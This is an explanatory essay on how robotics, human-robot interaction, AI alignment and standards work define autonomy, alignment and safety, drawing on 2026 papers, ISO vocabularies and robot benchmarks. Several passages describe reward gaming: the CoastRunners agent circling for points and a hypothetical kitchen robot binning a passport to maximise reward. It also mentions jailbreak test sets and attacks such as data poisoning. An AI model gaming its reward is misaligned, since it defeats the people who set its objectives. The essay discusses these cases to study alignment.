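# The missing common vocabulary for aligning autonomous robots

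## What is the missing framework, and who says it is missing?

An autonomous robot chooses at least some of its actions without a person directing each one. Alignment is agreement between what such a robot pursues or does and what people want or value. Control engineers, specialists in human-robot interaction, AI researchers, and the committees that write technical standards all work on aligning autonomous robots, but they use "autonomy", "alignment", "goal" and "safety" in different senses. Readers who compare their work often cannot tell whether two groups disagree or are talking about different things. Some researchers therefore say that the field lacks a framework, meaning a common set of concepts and definitions, ideally with a mathematical basis, in which people could state and compare the different approaches.

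### One kitchen, four descriptions

Suppose someone tells a household robot to tidy the kitchen. While clearing the counter, the robot puts a plastic chopping board on a stove that is still hot, because the stove is a free flat surface. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) includes plastic on a stove among its examples of dangers beyond the traditional notion of robot safety.

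A control engineer would start from the state of the system, a list of numbers such as joint angles, arm speed and the distance to the nearest person. If x(t) is the state at time t and F is the set of unsafe states, the robot is physically safe when x(t) lies outside F at every t. Once F is fixed, engineers can often give strong guarantees that a controller keeps the robot out of it. Sinha and colleagues credit this compact definition with decades of progress on cars, drones and space robots. But the arm in the kitchen hit nobody and dropped nothing, so it counts as safe under this definition unless someone had included the stove's temperature in x and "plastic on a hot stove" in F.

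A human-robot interaction researcher would ask whether the person in the doorway could tell from the arm's motion where the board was going, early enough to shout. Researchers call motion legible if it lets an observer infer the robot's intent as soon as possible, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the intent expects. If she assumed that tidying meant putting the board in the cupboard, the robot surprised her and might have felt unsafe even with the stove cold.

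An AI alignment researcher would ask whether the people who live in the house think the robot should have put the board there at all. Sinha and colleagues define misalignment as behaviour that violates the values of the people affected, or of society, even when the user means well. They look for it in three places. The first is the robot's reasoning, which was at fault if its plan was "use the nearest flat surface". The second is its action, which was at fault if the plan was fine but the arm slammed the board down and cracked it. The third is a mismatch between the two, such as a plan that named the cupboard and an arm that went to the stove, which makes the robot harder to oversee and debug. Their own example of a faulty action is a robot that crushes a bag of chips while picking it up. This example doesn't fit their definition well, because the definition concerns what a robot should do,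 not what it can do. A robot that crushes the chips because it cannot grip gently has a skill problem, and a control engineer would probably agree.

Someone who writes safety standards would check the paperwork to see whether the manufacturer had listed hot surfaces as a hazard, or potential source of harm. They would also check whether it had estimated the risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, and then reduced it. On this account, the mistake may have happened months before the robot reached the kitchen.

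These four terms refer to different things. The engineer examines a trajectory, the interaction researcher an observer's expectations, the alignment researcher a set of values, and the standards writer a design process. A robot can pass one of these examinations and fail another. A taxonomy alone does not resolve these differences. Sinha and colleagues would classify the board on the stove under semantic safety, which means avoiding harm that can be foreseen only by knowing what objects and situations mean. They group semantic safety with physical safety as "contextual hazards" and put misalignment in a separate category. They also place legibility and predictability under misalignment, which may surprise interaction researchers who have never used that term.

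### The basic concepts

A policy is the rule a robot uses to pick its next action. Formally, it is a function that takes what the robot senses, and perhaps what it remembers, and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. In most recent robots, the policy is a neural network.

In the plainest sense, a goal is a condition of the world that the robot is supposed to bring about, such as "every dish is in the rack", and it is either met or not. A reward is a number that the robot receives after each step, and it can vary by degree. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trial and error, adjusting its policy to increase the total reward it can expect. This total is usually the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

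Utility, a term from economics and decision theory, is a number that expresses how strongly somebody prefers an outcome. Reward looks similar on paper, but confusing the two causes trouble. Suppose the designer gives the kitchen robot one point for every object it removes from the counter. The robot can get the maximum reward by sweeping everything into the bin, including the owner's passport, even though this outcome has low utility for the owner. Much of the alignment literature is about this gap between the reward a designer was able to write down and the preferences it was meant to capture.

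A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* is a VLA paired with an "embodied reasoning" model that looks at the scene and makes a multi-step plan. Developers commonly train VLAs on recordings of people performing tasks, and Sinha and colleagues note that these recordings mostly show experts succeeding. A model trained only on such recordings has no written goal or reward function to inspect. Whatever it is "trying" to do is spread across the instruction, the demonstrations and a very large number of network weights. So a definition of alignment that begins by comparing the robot's goal with the human's is hard to apply to such a model.

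All of this assumes that a person supplies the task. In open-ended learning (OEL), the robot instead keeps acquiring knowledge and skills without a fixed list of tasks, often by setting its own goals. It is usually driven by intrinsic motivation, an internal signal that rewards exploration. In one version, the robot predicts what it will see next, and its reward is the size of its error. Such a robot may get stuck in front of anything that stays unpredictable, such as a pan of boiling water. Another version rewards growing competence, measured as the robot's current success rate at a self-chosen goal minus its success rate a while ago. Watching boiling water then earns no reward, because the robot never gets any better at predicting it.

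Neither signal refers to people. If a robot is rewarded for becoming more competent and is left alone in the kitchen overnight, it gains as much from learning to flick knives across the room as from learning to stack bowls, as long as it improves at the same rate.

### Who says a framework is missing

The researchers who proposed the purpose framework, a formal scheme for OEL robots, make the most direct complaint. In the April 2025 version of their paper, they described the missing framework as "conceptual, terminological, and formal". In the December 2025 version, they dropped "terminological" and wrote that the problem lacks a unifying conceptual and formal framework. They may simply have tightened the sentence, but they now claim less. Their remaining complaint is that nobody has worked out the concepts and the mathematics, which is different from saying that people use the same words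 for different things.

A second group of researchers is concerned with coverage. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) review more than 500 papers, some on AI systems that act in the physical world and others on the safety of vision and language models that have no body. They say their taxonomy "unifies fragmented lines of work", and they go through nine earlier surveys to show the fragmentation. One covers the robustness of navigation but not manipulation or human-robot interaction. Another covers failures of world models, the internal models a robot uses to predict what will happen. A third lists risks from a policy perspective without analysing how any particular attack works. The new taxonomy sorts everything by the layer of the robot that it affects: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and finally "agentic" systems with lasting memory and the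 ability to use tools.

This is decent evidence that the research is scattered, but weaker evidence that a common vocabulary is missing, because a field can have dozens of partial surveys and still agree on what its words mean. The taxonomy also mostly covers attacks, including tampered sensors, poisoned training data, and jailbreaks, which are instructions worded to get around a system's rules. Nobody attacked the robot that put the chopping board on the stove, and it is not obvious where that failure would fit in the taxonomy.

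Sinha and colleagues identify a more specific gap. The definition of physical safety needs a state space, and they consider it extremely challenging to define one that captures both where things are and what they mean. Writing out all the semantic rules instead (no peanuts for the allergic guest, no uncut blueberries for a one-year-old, no blanket on the space heater) is infeasible because the list never ends. They call for a synthesis of existing approaches to safety, but leave open whether one set of methods can handle both physical and semantic safety. If the two need separate techniques, a unified framework might still help people compare results, but it would not give them a single way of building safe robots.

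All three groups claim a gap in the same paper in which they offer something to fill it. Papers usually do this, and it doesn't make the gap imaginary, but it does mean that each group describes the gap as a lack of what it contributes: definitions and proofs in the first case, an attack taxonomy in the second, and a research agenda in the third.

### The autonomy-alignment problem

The purpose framework's proposers call the underlying difficulty the autonomy-alignment problem, which is how to let a robot learn and choose freely while it still serves human objectives and respects human limits. Solving it requires the robot to do what people prescribe, avoid what they forbid, and make good use of whatever freedom is left.

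Each of these requirements is easy to meet if you ignore the others. A robot that never moves breaks no prohibitions, and one that follows a fixed script for clearing the counter does what its owner prescribed until something changes, such as the owner buying a new kettle. Meeting all the requirements together is harder. The command "tidy the kitchen" prescribes a result but specifies almost nothing about how to achieve it, and most of the prohibitions are unspoken. Sinha and colleagues point out that a similar command, "clean the kitchen", includes an expectation that the robot won't mix bleach with ammonia, although no owner would think to mention it.

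The third demand is the least familiar, and OEL robots differ most from ordinary ones here. Suppose the robot has finished the counter without breaking any rules and has six hours until breakfast. It could practise handling wet glasses, which would be useful tomorrow, or spend the night perfecting a way of balancing spoons. Balancing spoons meets the first two demands, since it violates no instruction and crosses no limit, but it wastes the robot's learning on a useless skill.

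Prescribing more of the robot's behavior, for instance with a nightly practice schedule, removes some of the freedom that made the robot worth having. It also requires the schedule's author to foresee what the household will need, a job that open-ended learning was supposed to take over. Prohibiting more also limits what the robot can usefully do. A rule against touching anything hot would prevent the chopping board accident, but it would also prevent cooking. The practical question is how much guidance a robot needs to use its freedom on things that people care about, and what form that guidance should take. The purpose framework addresses this with formal definitions of what people want a robot to learn, do or avoid.

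### What robots could do in late 2026

For a long time these worries were mostly hypothetical, because few robots could do enough in a kitchen to cause much trouble. That is changing quickly but unevenly.

On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable VLA to date. The main trial took place on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid called Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle required (Infobae, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz*, 2026). It succeeded 96% of the time in what the company calls a pilot. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult (UA.News, *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*). A household robot needs to handle a broad range of tasks, but the same article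 reports Parada saying that developers have to choose between that range and maximum accuracy in specific scenarios.

The same announcement uses "safety" in two senses. Infobae reports that safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby, which is roughly what a control engineer means by safety. DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of disguised requests for dangerous actions, where a robot counts as safe if it refuses. A robot could do very well on one measure and badly on the other.

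General-purpose language models that are not VLAs can now operate robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them write and run code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model had five practice episodes per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, including every episode of the toy piano, abacus and conveyor-belt assembly tasks.

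The models did badly at housework. Across all nine models and 90 attempts, five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. Grasping was a persistent problem. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf involved pressing the box between the robot's palms, without closing the fingers around it. Nobody had prescribed this method, so it is a small example of the third demand, a robot filling in what its instructions left open, and it worked for the box. In a separate experiment, the firm told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. Whether that counts as misalignment or clumsiness depends on whose definitions one uses.

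The robot did not choose its own tasks in either trial. People decided that Apollo 2 would sort brackets and wrote the ten goals in the simulation. The late-2026 results therefore make the first two demands urgent, but they provide much less evidence about robots that decide for themselves what to learn. The closest either trial came to open-ended learning was the handful of practice episodes, after which a model selected what to record.

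The pace of progress is a reason not to rely too heavily on that distinction. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot-control benchmarks and looks at how many of the tasks the best system can complete in at least four out of five attempts. That share grew by 8 percentage points over a whole year, from 17% to 25%, and then by another 18 points in the next three months, to 43%. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has some interest in reporting rapid progress, but it also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. General language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robot control. This matters for vocabulary because language models, for which alignment researchers developed much of their terminology, are now driving the machines for which control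 engineers developed theirs.

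## What do researchers mean by an autonomous robot?

The humanoid that sorted brackets at the Mercedes-Benz plants moved its arms without anyone steering them, but people chose the brackets, the bins and the order of the trays. Researchers would disagree about whether those human choices keep the robot from being autonomous. "Autonomous" has at least five senses in robotics and the philosophy around it, and the strongest requires far more of a robot than the weakest.

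### Five senses, with a robot for each

In the weakest sense, a robot is autonomous if it runs without an operator. A robot vacuum that cleans while its owner is at work qualifies, but a telepresence robot, which is roughly a screen on wheels that somebody drives from another building, does not. This sense doesn't require intelligence, so a robot that moved at random would also qualify.

A robot can also be autonomous in choosing how to reach a goal that somebody else has set. A delivery robot's customer supplies an address, and the robot works out which pavement to take and how to get round a parked van. Most engineers seem to mean something like this. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance, particularly from human operators.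 According to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), the technical term originally meant only this flexibility about means. On a conveyor belt or an assembly line, engineers specify both the goal and every step towards it, so they needed a new term for a machine that had some freedom in choosing the steps.

A more autonomous robot sets its own sub-goals. Suppose the owner asks for soup in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the robot decides, without being told to, to spend ten minutes learning how the tap works because nearly everything else depends on water.

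A robot that could set its own final goals would have much more autonomy. It could abandon the soup and start mapping the garden, even though no one's instructions called for a map. None of the robots described so far does this. In *Limits of Autonomy*, Bryson (2026) says robots that proactively determine their own behaviour are probably "a total anthropomorphic myth", but concedes that many people have been obsessed with the idea. However, "behaviour" is a broad word, and robots that determine some of their behaviour by picking their own practice exercises are not a myth.

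The strongest sense of "autonomous" comes from the word's Greek roots, *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) sorts the main accounts of human autonomy into those about self-determination, meaning inner control over one's choices and identity, and those about independence from outside forces. On one self-determination view, a person who wants to overeat but wishes she didn't want to is autonomous if she can step back and choose which desire to act on. Kant set a higher standard, under which an autonomous person follows a universal moral law rather than her inclinations. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) describes a further dispute over whether a person can be autonomous whatever her values are or must hold the right ones.

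A hospital robot would be autonomous in this sense if it could question whether it ought to wake patients at six, and change its conduct on moral grounds it accepted as its own. Refusing an order is not enough. *What is an intelligent system?* (Molina, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects a passenger's request to ignore traffic laws. The developer built that priority in permanently, so the car is following the developer's rule rather than one it adopted itself.

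Gransche, in *Normgiving Technology?*, concludes that machines always remain heteronomous, meaning subject to laws from elsewhere, and that "technical autonomy" is a metaphor borrowed from people. Battaglia separates autonomy as a condition of moral agency from autonomy as a description of what a system can do. Battaglia thinks this distinction supports, at least in principle, the argument that giving machines authority over human life and death is wrong however advanced they become. That argument also needs the premise that only moral agents may hold such authority, which people who accept the distinction could still dispute.

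These senses of autonomy are not successive levels. A robot that sets its own sub-goals but checks with its owner before every movement would be more autonomous than the vacuum in one sense and less autonomous in another.

### What 500 papers meant by the word

The best evidence on how researchers use the term comes from Kim and colleagues' systematic review of human-robot interaction (HRI) research. They searched two conferences and two journals for words beginning with "auton" in the title, abstract or keywords, through July 2023. After they dropped 262 items in other formats, such as videos and extended abstracts, 500 research papers remained. Four researchers annotated 40 of these together until they agreed on a procedure. A single researcher then annotated each of the other 460, consulting colleagues about ambiguous cases.

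Only 98 of the papers, fewer than one in five, explicitly defined "autonomous". In another 137, the annotators had to infer a definition. In 238, the word was only a label, as in "autonomous social robot", with no indication of what it meant. Of the remaining papers, 16 mentioned robot autonomy only when summarising related work, and 11 were about human autonomy. The number of papers using the word rose from 32 in 2008 to 75 in 2022.

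The researchers sorted the 235 definitions into six forms of autonomy, which they worked out as the review went along.

| Form | What it measures | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | How far the human operator stays out of it while the robot runs | 178 | A vacuum cleans a room alone |
| Shared | How far operator and robot both work intentionally at the task | 49 | An arm picks items off a shelf while a person sets its speed and direction |
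| Cognitive | How far the robot reasons, decides or makes moral judgements | 34 | A robot works out a new way to handle an object when the operator's plan fails |
| Non-deterministic | How much of the behaviour nobody specified in advance | 18 | A robot receives a destination instead of a list of turns |
| Physical | How far the robot takes physical action, including how freely it moves and how long its energy lasts | 4 | A drone recharges itself and keeps flying |
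| Intentional | How far the robot itself works towards a goal | 3 | A game-playing robot picks moves that improve its chance of winning |

The counts add up to more than 235 because a paper could count under more than one form. Operational autonomy accounts for about three quarters of the definitions. Kim and colleagues also assume that the 238 papers with only a bare label use it in the operational sense, if in any. That is plausible, but it isn't based on a count.

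I would expect an operator-centred meaning to do well in these venues, since HRI is the study of people dealing with robots.

The review therefore cannot show how control engineers or open-ended learning researchers use the word. The counts of three and four are also so small that one annotator's reading of one paper could change them noticeably.

Many HRI models treat control as a fixed sum, so that a human who does 90% of the work leaves 10% for the robot. Kim and colleagues instead use two axes. Operational autonomy rises as the human operator withdraws, and intentional autonomy rises as the robot does more goal-directed work of its own. A teleoperated robot is low on both, because a person drives it and it would otherwise stand idle. A drone swarm typically needs a lot of human involvement too, so its operational autonomy is equally low, but its intentional autonomy is high because the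 drones do so much themselves. A scale of operator involvement alone would give these two the same score. A robot that wanders around a building with no destination has high operational autonomy and low intentional autonomy, since nobody operates it and it isn't trying to get anywhere.

Shared autonomy is the region of the diagram where both parties are intentionally involved. They may act at the same time or take turns, as when someone carries a robot vacuum from room to room and it cleans each room by itself.

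Some of the other boundaries are blurry. Kim and colleagues admit that they don't know how to measure non-deterministic autonomy. They mention counting the "if" statements in the code as one possibility, but however many there are, the code still determines what the robot does in any given situation.

Intentional autonomy may not distinguish robots that set their own goals from robots whose goals are set by a designer. It requires a robot to "know" its goal, but only in the sense that an internal representation of the goal keeps the robot on target. Kim and colleagues say it concerns internal goals, not externally imposed ones, yet their example is a robot that plays a game to win, a goal that a designer presumably chose. They list setting goals under cognitive autonomy instead. An open-ended learner that invents its goals and a chess robot with one fixed goal could therefore get the same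 intentional score, even though the difference between them is central to the autonomy-alignment problem.

### How autonomy can both raise and lower trust

Kim and colleagues motivate their taxonomy with two conflicting findings from their corpus. One study found that people trust a robot more as its autonomy increases, and another found that they trust it less. Kim and colleagues attribute the conflict to the studies' different forms of autonomy. The first appears to measure how little a human intervenes, while the second seems to be about the robot's cognitive capabilities.

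Both findings could hold for one kitchen robot. If it stops calling for help with wet glasses, its operational autonomy rises, and the owner may trust it more because it looks reliable. Its cognitive autonomy rises if it starts deciding which of her things are clutter, and she may then trust it less because she no longer knows what it will do. A researcher who raises both kinds of autonomy together and reports "the effect of autonomy" could find that trust rises or falls, depending on how much each kind changed.

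This is a good hypothesis, but the review by Kim and colleagues does not establish it, since they ran no experiment to test it. They hedge their reading of the two studies with "appears" and "seems". The study that found lower trust, by Babel, Kraus and Baumann, was a qualitative field study of a robot in a public place, so the setting or the method might explain the difference just as well. A proper test would use one robot and separately vary whether it has an operator and whether its decisions are scripted or its own.

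Separating the meanings of "autonomy" doesn't remove every apparent conflict either. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) describes a grasping experiment by Collier and colleagues in which more robot autonomy improved task performance but reduced users' sense of agency, their feeling of being in control. Whether the added autonomy was an improvement depends on which outcome one cares about. The same paper points to end-user programming, in which people instruct the robot beforehand and then let it work alone, as a way to soften the trade-off. This gives people more control without needing an operator at runtime, which would be hard to describe on a scale where more control for the robot means less for the person.

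### What a scale from one to ten leaves out

*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) traces the ten-level versions of these scales to a 1978 taxonomy by Sheridan and Verplank, which Endsley and Kaber revised in 1999 from the perspective of the human operator.

Molina offers a similar but shorter scale, with five levels, that is easier to follow. In the kitchen, a level 1 system tells the owner that the stove is hot, and she decides what to do. At level 2, it recommends moving the chopping board, but she moves it. At level 3, the robot moves things itself after she confirms each action. At level 4, it works while she watches and can step in. At level 5, she specifies the task and the robot does the rest. "Fully autonomous" on this scale therefore means complete freedom over how to do a task that a person has chosen. The scale has no separate level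 for a robot that chooses its own goals.

In 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began hosting a working group that produced a more elaborate framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), initially to support a US Army programme. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, plan, decide and act to achieve goals that a human operator or another system has assigned. It describes a system along three axes: the complexity of its missions, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from humans. Only independence from humans determines the "level of autonomy". Kim and colleagues count ALFUS among the one-dimensional scales, which is accurate for the level but not for the whole framework, since the level leaves out mission complexity and environmental difficulty.

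Beer, Fisk and Rogers adapted the idea to HRI in 2014 with ten levels of robot autonomy. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) explains that these levels focus on how the human and the robot divide up sensing, planning and acting. Their definition of autonomy, which Kim and colleagues quote, allows for a goal "either given to or created by the robot". Being given a goal is very different from creating one, but the definition mentions this only in a parenthesis, and a scale built on sensing, planning and acting doesn't represent it separately.

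A single scale of autonomy also leaves out the range of situations that a robot can handle. Suppose robot A clears one familiar counter and never needs help, while robot B works in any kitchen but calls its owner twice an hour. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) separates the level of autonomy from its scope, and points out that widening the scope may involve tasks that the system cannot do fully alone. Robot A has a higher level and robot B has a wider scope, so neither is more autonomous overall. Combining level and scope into one score requires deciding how much extra scope makes up for a lower level, and a hospital would probably decide this differently from a warehouse.

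It also matters whose independence the scale measures. *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy* (2016) gives the example of a highly automated weapon. Its operators see it as automatic, while their opponents, who cannot control it, see it as autonomous. The paper also notes that the car industry's SAE J3016 standard grades "automation" rather than autonomy.

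Levels for software agents have similar problems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes scales based on the agent's task performance, on the agent's role and on the user's role, so "level 3" may mean quite different things. Pittman reports that Bradshaw and colleagues consider discrete levels meaningless at best and dangerous at worst. That seems a fair warning about comparing a robot vacuum with a drone, but too harsh for two versions of the same robot doing the same job in the same room, where levels can help show how much supervision each version needs.

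### Two ISO definitions and a vacuum cleaner

Two international standards define autonomy in incompatible ways. ISO 8373 is the robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and ISO/IEC 22989 is the artificial intelligence vocabulary that ISO publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

ISO 8373, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The draft revision (2025) keeps this wording. A note in the draft says the degree of autonomy can be evaluated by the quality of decision-making and by independence from humans. Both editions also define a robot as a mechanism with "a degree of autonomy", so "autonomous robot" is nearly redundant under the standard. The draft classes a teleoperated remote manipulator as a "robotic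 device", which lacks some characteristics of a robot.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022) reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that functions without human intervention under specified conditions is only "automatic". Even an AI agent, which senses its environment and acts to achieve its goals, is an "automated" entity in this vocabulary. AI developers following this standard would therefore use "automation" for nearly the same thing that roboticists following another ISO standard call "autonomy".

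bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute, notes that the AI definition contradicts several others in which people set the goals in advance. The two ISO definitions are logically independent, which is slightly different. A robot could do its assigned job alone and be unable to change its goal. Another could decide by itself to switch from vacuuming to watering plants, and then need a person to rescue it from every rug. The first would be autonomous only under ISO 8373, and the second only under ISO/IEC 22989.

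An ordinary robot vacuum that detects walls, steers around chairs and returns to its dock when the battery runs low has autonomy under ISO 8373. It performs its intended task, cleaning the floor, by acting on what it senses, and nobody intervenes. The draft also lists cleaning among the tasks of a service robot in personal use. A vacuum that gets stuck under a cabinet every evening has less autonomy, but it still has some. A machine that followed a fixed pattern and sensed nothing would have none, even if it never needed help.

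Under ISO/IEC 22989, the same vacuum is automatic and not autonomous, because the manufacturer decided that it would clean floors, the owner decided which floors, and the vacuum can't change either decision. The standard makes better sense if "goal" means the system's overall purpose and not a temporary target. If temporary targets counted, the vacuum could be said to change its goal when its battery runs low and it stops cleaning to return to its dock. Almost any machine with two modes would then be autonomous, and the distinction between "autonomous" and "automatic" would no longer be useful.

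*Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) treats a robot vacuum's autonomy as replacing human decisions about when and where to vacuum, not as the vacuuming itself. A vacuum that starts only when somebody presses a button would therefore be less autonomous than one that detects crumbs after breakfast and starts on its own. Neither ISO definition directly captures this difference.

### Where automation ends

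*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group working on open-ended learning, is mainly about tolerable failures of alignment, but it also distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones. It places the boundary between the two ISO positions. An automated system, such as the paper's example of a driverless underground train, executes predetermined sequences of actions. It may respond differently to different inputs, but it strictly follows prescriptive rules and cannot learn or develop its own goals. An autonomous system must make decisions independently, and will usually also learn and change itself as it operates.

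They then describe several grades of autonomy. At the low end, a robot finds the best strategy for a goal that someone else has set. Their example is reinforcement learning, where a developer or user defines the reward. At a higher grade, a robot generates sub-goals, sets itself tasks and builds skills that it can later combine to do the assigned job. The final task is still given, and the robot still chooses using heuristics that designers supplied, but those heuristics don't determine which goals it will set or which skills it will acquire. Van Lier and colleagues call this "decisional and not merely behavioral autonomy".

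Open-ended learning is at the top of their range. The robot has no specific task, only the meta-task of learning as much as possible. Intrinsic motivation can lead it to new goals, which then become targets for further learning. Even this robot did not choose the meta-task. They set aside the choice of final goals in a footnote, as a feature of "human or full autonomy".

These grades are more informative for self-directed robots than a scale of operator involvement, because they are based on which decisions the robot is allowed to make. The comparison below applies all three definitions to the same machines.

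| Machine | ISO 8373 | van Lier and colleagues | ISO/IEC 22989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum with fixed rules | Autonomous | Automated | Automatic |
| Vacuum that learns the best route by trial and error | Autonomous | Autonomous, low grade | Automatic |
| Kitchen robot that sets sub-goals for an assigned meal | Autonomous | Autonomous, higher grade | Automatic, if "goal" means the overall purpose |
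| Open-ended learner | Autonomous for its intended tasks | Autonomous, highest grade | Depends on what counts as its goal or domain of use |

The open-ended learner is hard to classify under either standard. ISO 8373 refers to "intended tasks", but balancing spoons all night is not a task anyone intended for the robot. Under ISO/IEC 22989, one could argue that the robot never changes its goal, which is to learn, or that a kitchen robot modifies its intended domain of use when it teaches itself to repair chairs.

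The line between automated and autonomous is also less firm than the example of the underground train suggests. If developers stop training a vision-language-action model before they install it in a robot, its weights stay fixed, so the same images, instruction and internal state give the same output, apart from any randomness the developers build in. In that respect it is no freer to deviate than the train. But no engineer wrote its rules, and it can respond to scenes nobody listed in advance. If that is enough for autonomy, the boundary depends on how the rules came about and how general they are, not on whether the machine can depart from them. Van Lier and colleagues say only that independent decision-making "usually" leads to learning, so a robot that no longer learns could still be autonomous, but they don't say whether it would be.

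They also acknowledge that open-ended learning is far from most applied robotics, where developers build machines for specific purposes. They expect open-ended learning techniques to be useful when a task is underspecified or the surroundings change. Someone who buys a kitchen robot that learns this way can restrict it to the kitchen, but neither the buyer nor the manufacturer can fully anticipate what it will learn there.

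## What do researchers mean by an aligned robot?

A buyer who cannot predict what a robot will learn may still hope that it is aligned, so that whatever it learns is acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues say the strength of alignment is that it redirects a robot's autonomy without reducing it. But "aligned" has about as many senses as "autonomous". In most of them, two things agree, but researchers differ about which two. A robot's behaviour may agree with an order, a wish or a moral principle, or its idea of a clean plate may agree with its owner's. "Aligning" can also mean a kind of training, and van Lier and colleagues also write about aligning a robot's appearance with what its body can do.

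### Six things a robot's behaviour could agree with

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system's behaviour, mostly for cases with one person and one machine. Suppose a robot's owner says, "Throw out everything in the fridge that's past its date." The robot would do something different under each target.

| The robot agrees with her | What it does |
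|---|---|
| Instructions | Bins everything past its date, including mustard that expired yesterday |
| Expressed intentions | Bins food that has gone off and keeps the mustard |
| Revealed preferences | Keeps the old yoghurt too, because she often eats it a week late |
| Informed preferences | Bins the yoghurt, because she would refuse it if she knew the fridge had been off all night |
| Interests | Also bins a fresh cream cake that is bad for her heart |
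| Values | Leaves her flatmate's food alone, because it isn't hers to throw out |

Gabriel finds a fault in every target. Literal obedience fails because people rarely say everything they care about. For example, an AI agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled to collect points and never finished the race. Following people's intentions fixes this, but people can intend harmful things, or intend something sensible based on a mistake.

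A robot that learns from revealed preferences has to find a reward function R under which the owner's observed choices would earn the most total reward, but many functions always fit. If R is zero everywhere, every choice ties for best, so it fits any behaviour. If a more sensible R fits, so does 2R. Designers can only choose among these functions by making assumptions about how rational people are. For example, the owner who eats old yoghurt may like it that way, or she may never look at the lid. Everyday behaviour also reveals little about what she would want in emergencies, which are rare but matter a great deal.

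Even a perfect record of her preferences could be a bad guide for her robot. People sometimes want things that harm them, or want to control or hurt others, and people who have had little may stop wanting more. Correcting for ignorance and bad reasoning removes some of these problems, but a well-informed person can still be malicious. A robot that served her interests would not help her harm herself, but it still wouldn't be entitled to steal for her, even if stealing might be in her interest.

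Gabriel favours values, or more exactly people's beliefs about value, because in practice designers could build those in. On this definition, an aligned machine does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". The definition doesn't settle whose view takes priority when the two disagree. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that the definition is also too vague to put into practice. The paper instead treats values as the criteria people use when choosing, except those that are merely a means to something else. If the owner keeps the cake because she wants to treat her guests well, hospitality is one of her values, but if she keeps it only to save a trip to the shop, convenience may be just a means. Researchers can at least ask people about choices like these.

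Preferences and values are easy to conflate. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, writes that alignment strategies tend to treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values, which would make a machine aligned with preferences automatically aligned with values. Van Lier and colleagues explicitly choose values. Sinha and colleagues refer to values in their general definition of misalignment and to preferences in their account of misaligned action.

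Gabriel also separates the technical question of how to build values into a machine from the normative question of which values to choose, and doubts that engineers can solve the first and leave the second for later. Reinforcement learning maximises total reward, which suits moral theories that tell people to maximise the good. It suits theories of rights less well, because a right forbids certain acts however much good they would do. A robotics team may therefore narrow its choice of values when it chooses a training method.

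### A review of 172 papers

The most systematic study of the word is *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, by McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025). They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for English-language computer science papers published up to November 2023, and got 734 results. They kept 128 after screening and added another 44 from the bibliographies of those papers. A single researcher labelled passages in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 papers by topic. The team then set aside 87, including papers on AI governance or on one particular value, and the same researcher labelled the remaining 85 in full.

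McKinlay and colleagues call the definitions of value alignment in their review "diverse and often shallow". Some authors define it as coordinating the objective functions of a person and a machine. Others state a broad goal without saying how to reach it, and one group defines it through preferences between norms. The review names three papers that give no definition.

The review doesn't report how common missing definitions are, and its sample couldn't show this. At the full-text stage, it included only papers that both attempted to define value alignment and discussed the difficulties of achieving it, which should have excluded many papers that never define the term. Kim and colleagues' count of how rarely papers define "autonomous" is much better evidence of missing definitions.

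The review also stops in 2023, and Scopus leaves out most workshops and many computer science conferences, so it offers little evidence about the robots and language models of 2026. But *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, makes the same complaint, finding that researchers have under-examined what human values are and whose values AI should follow.

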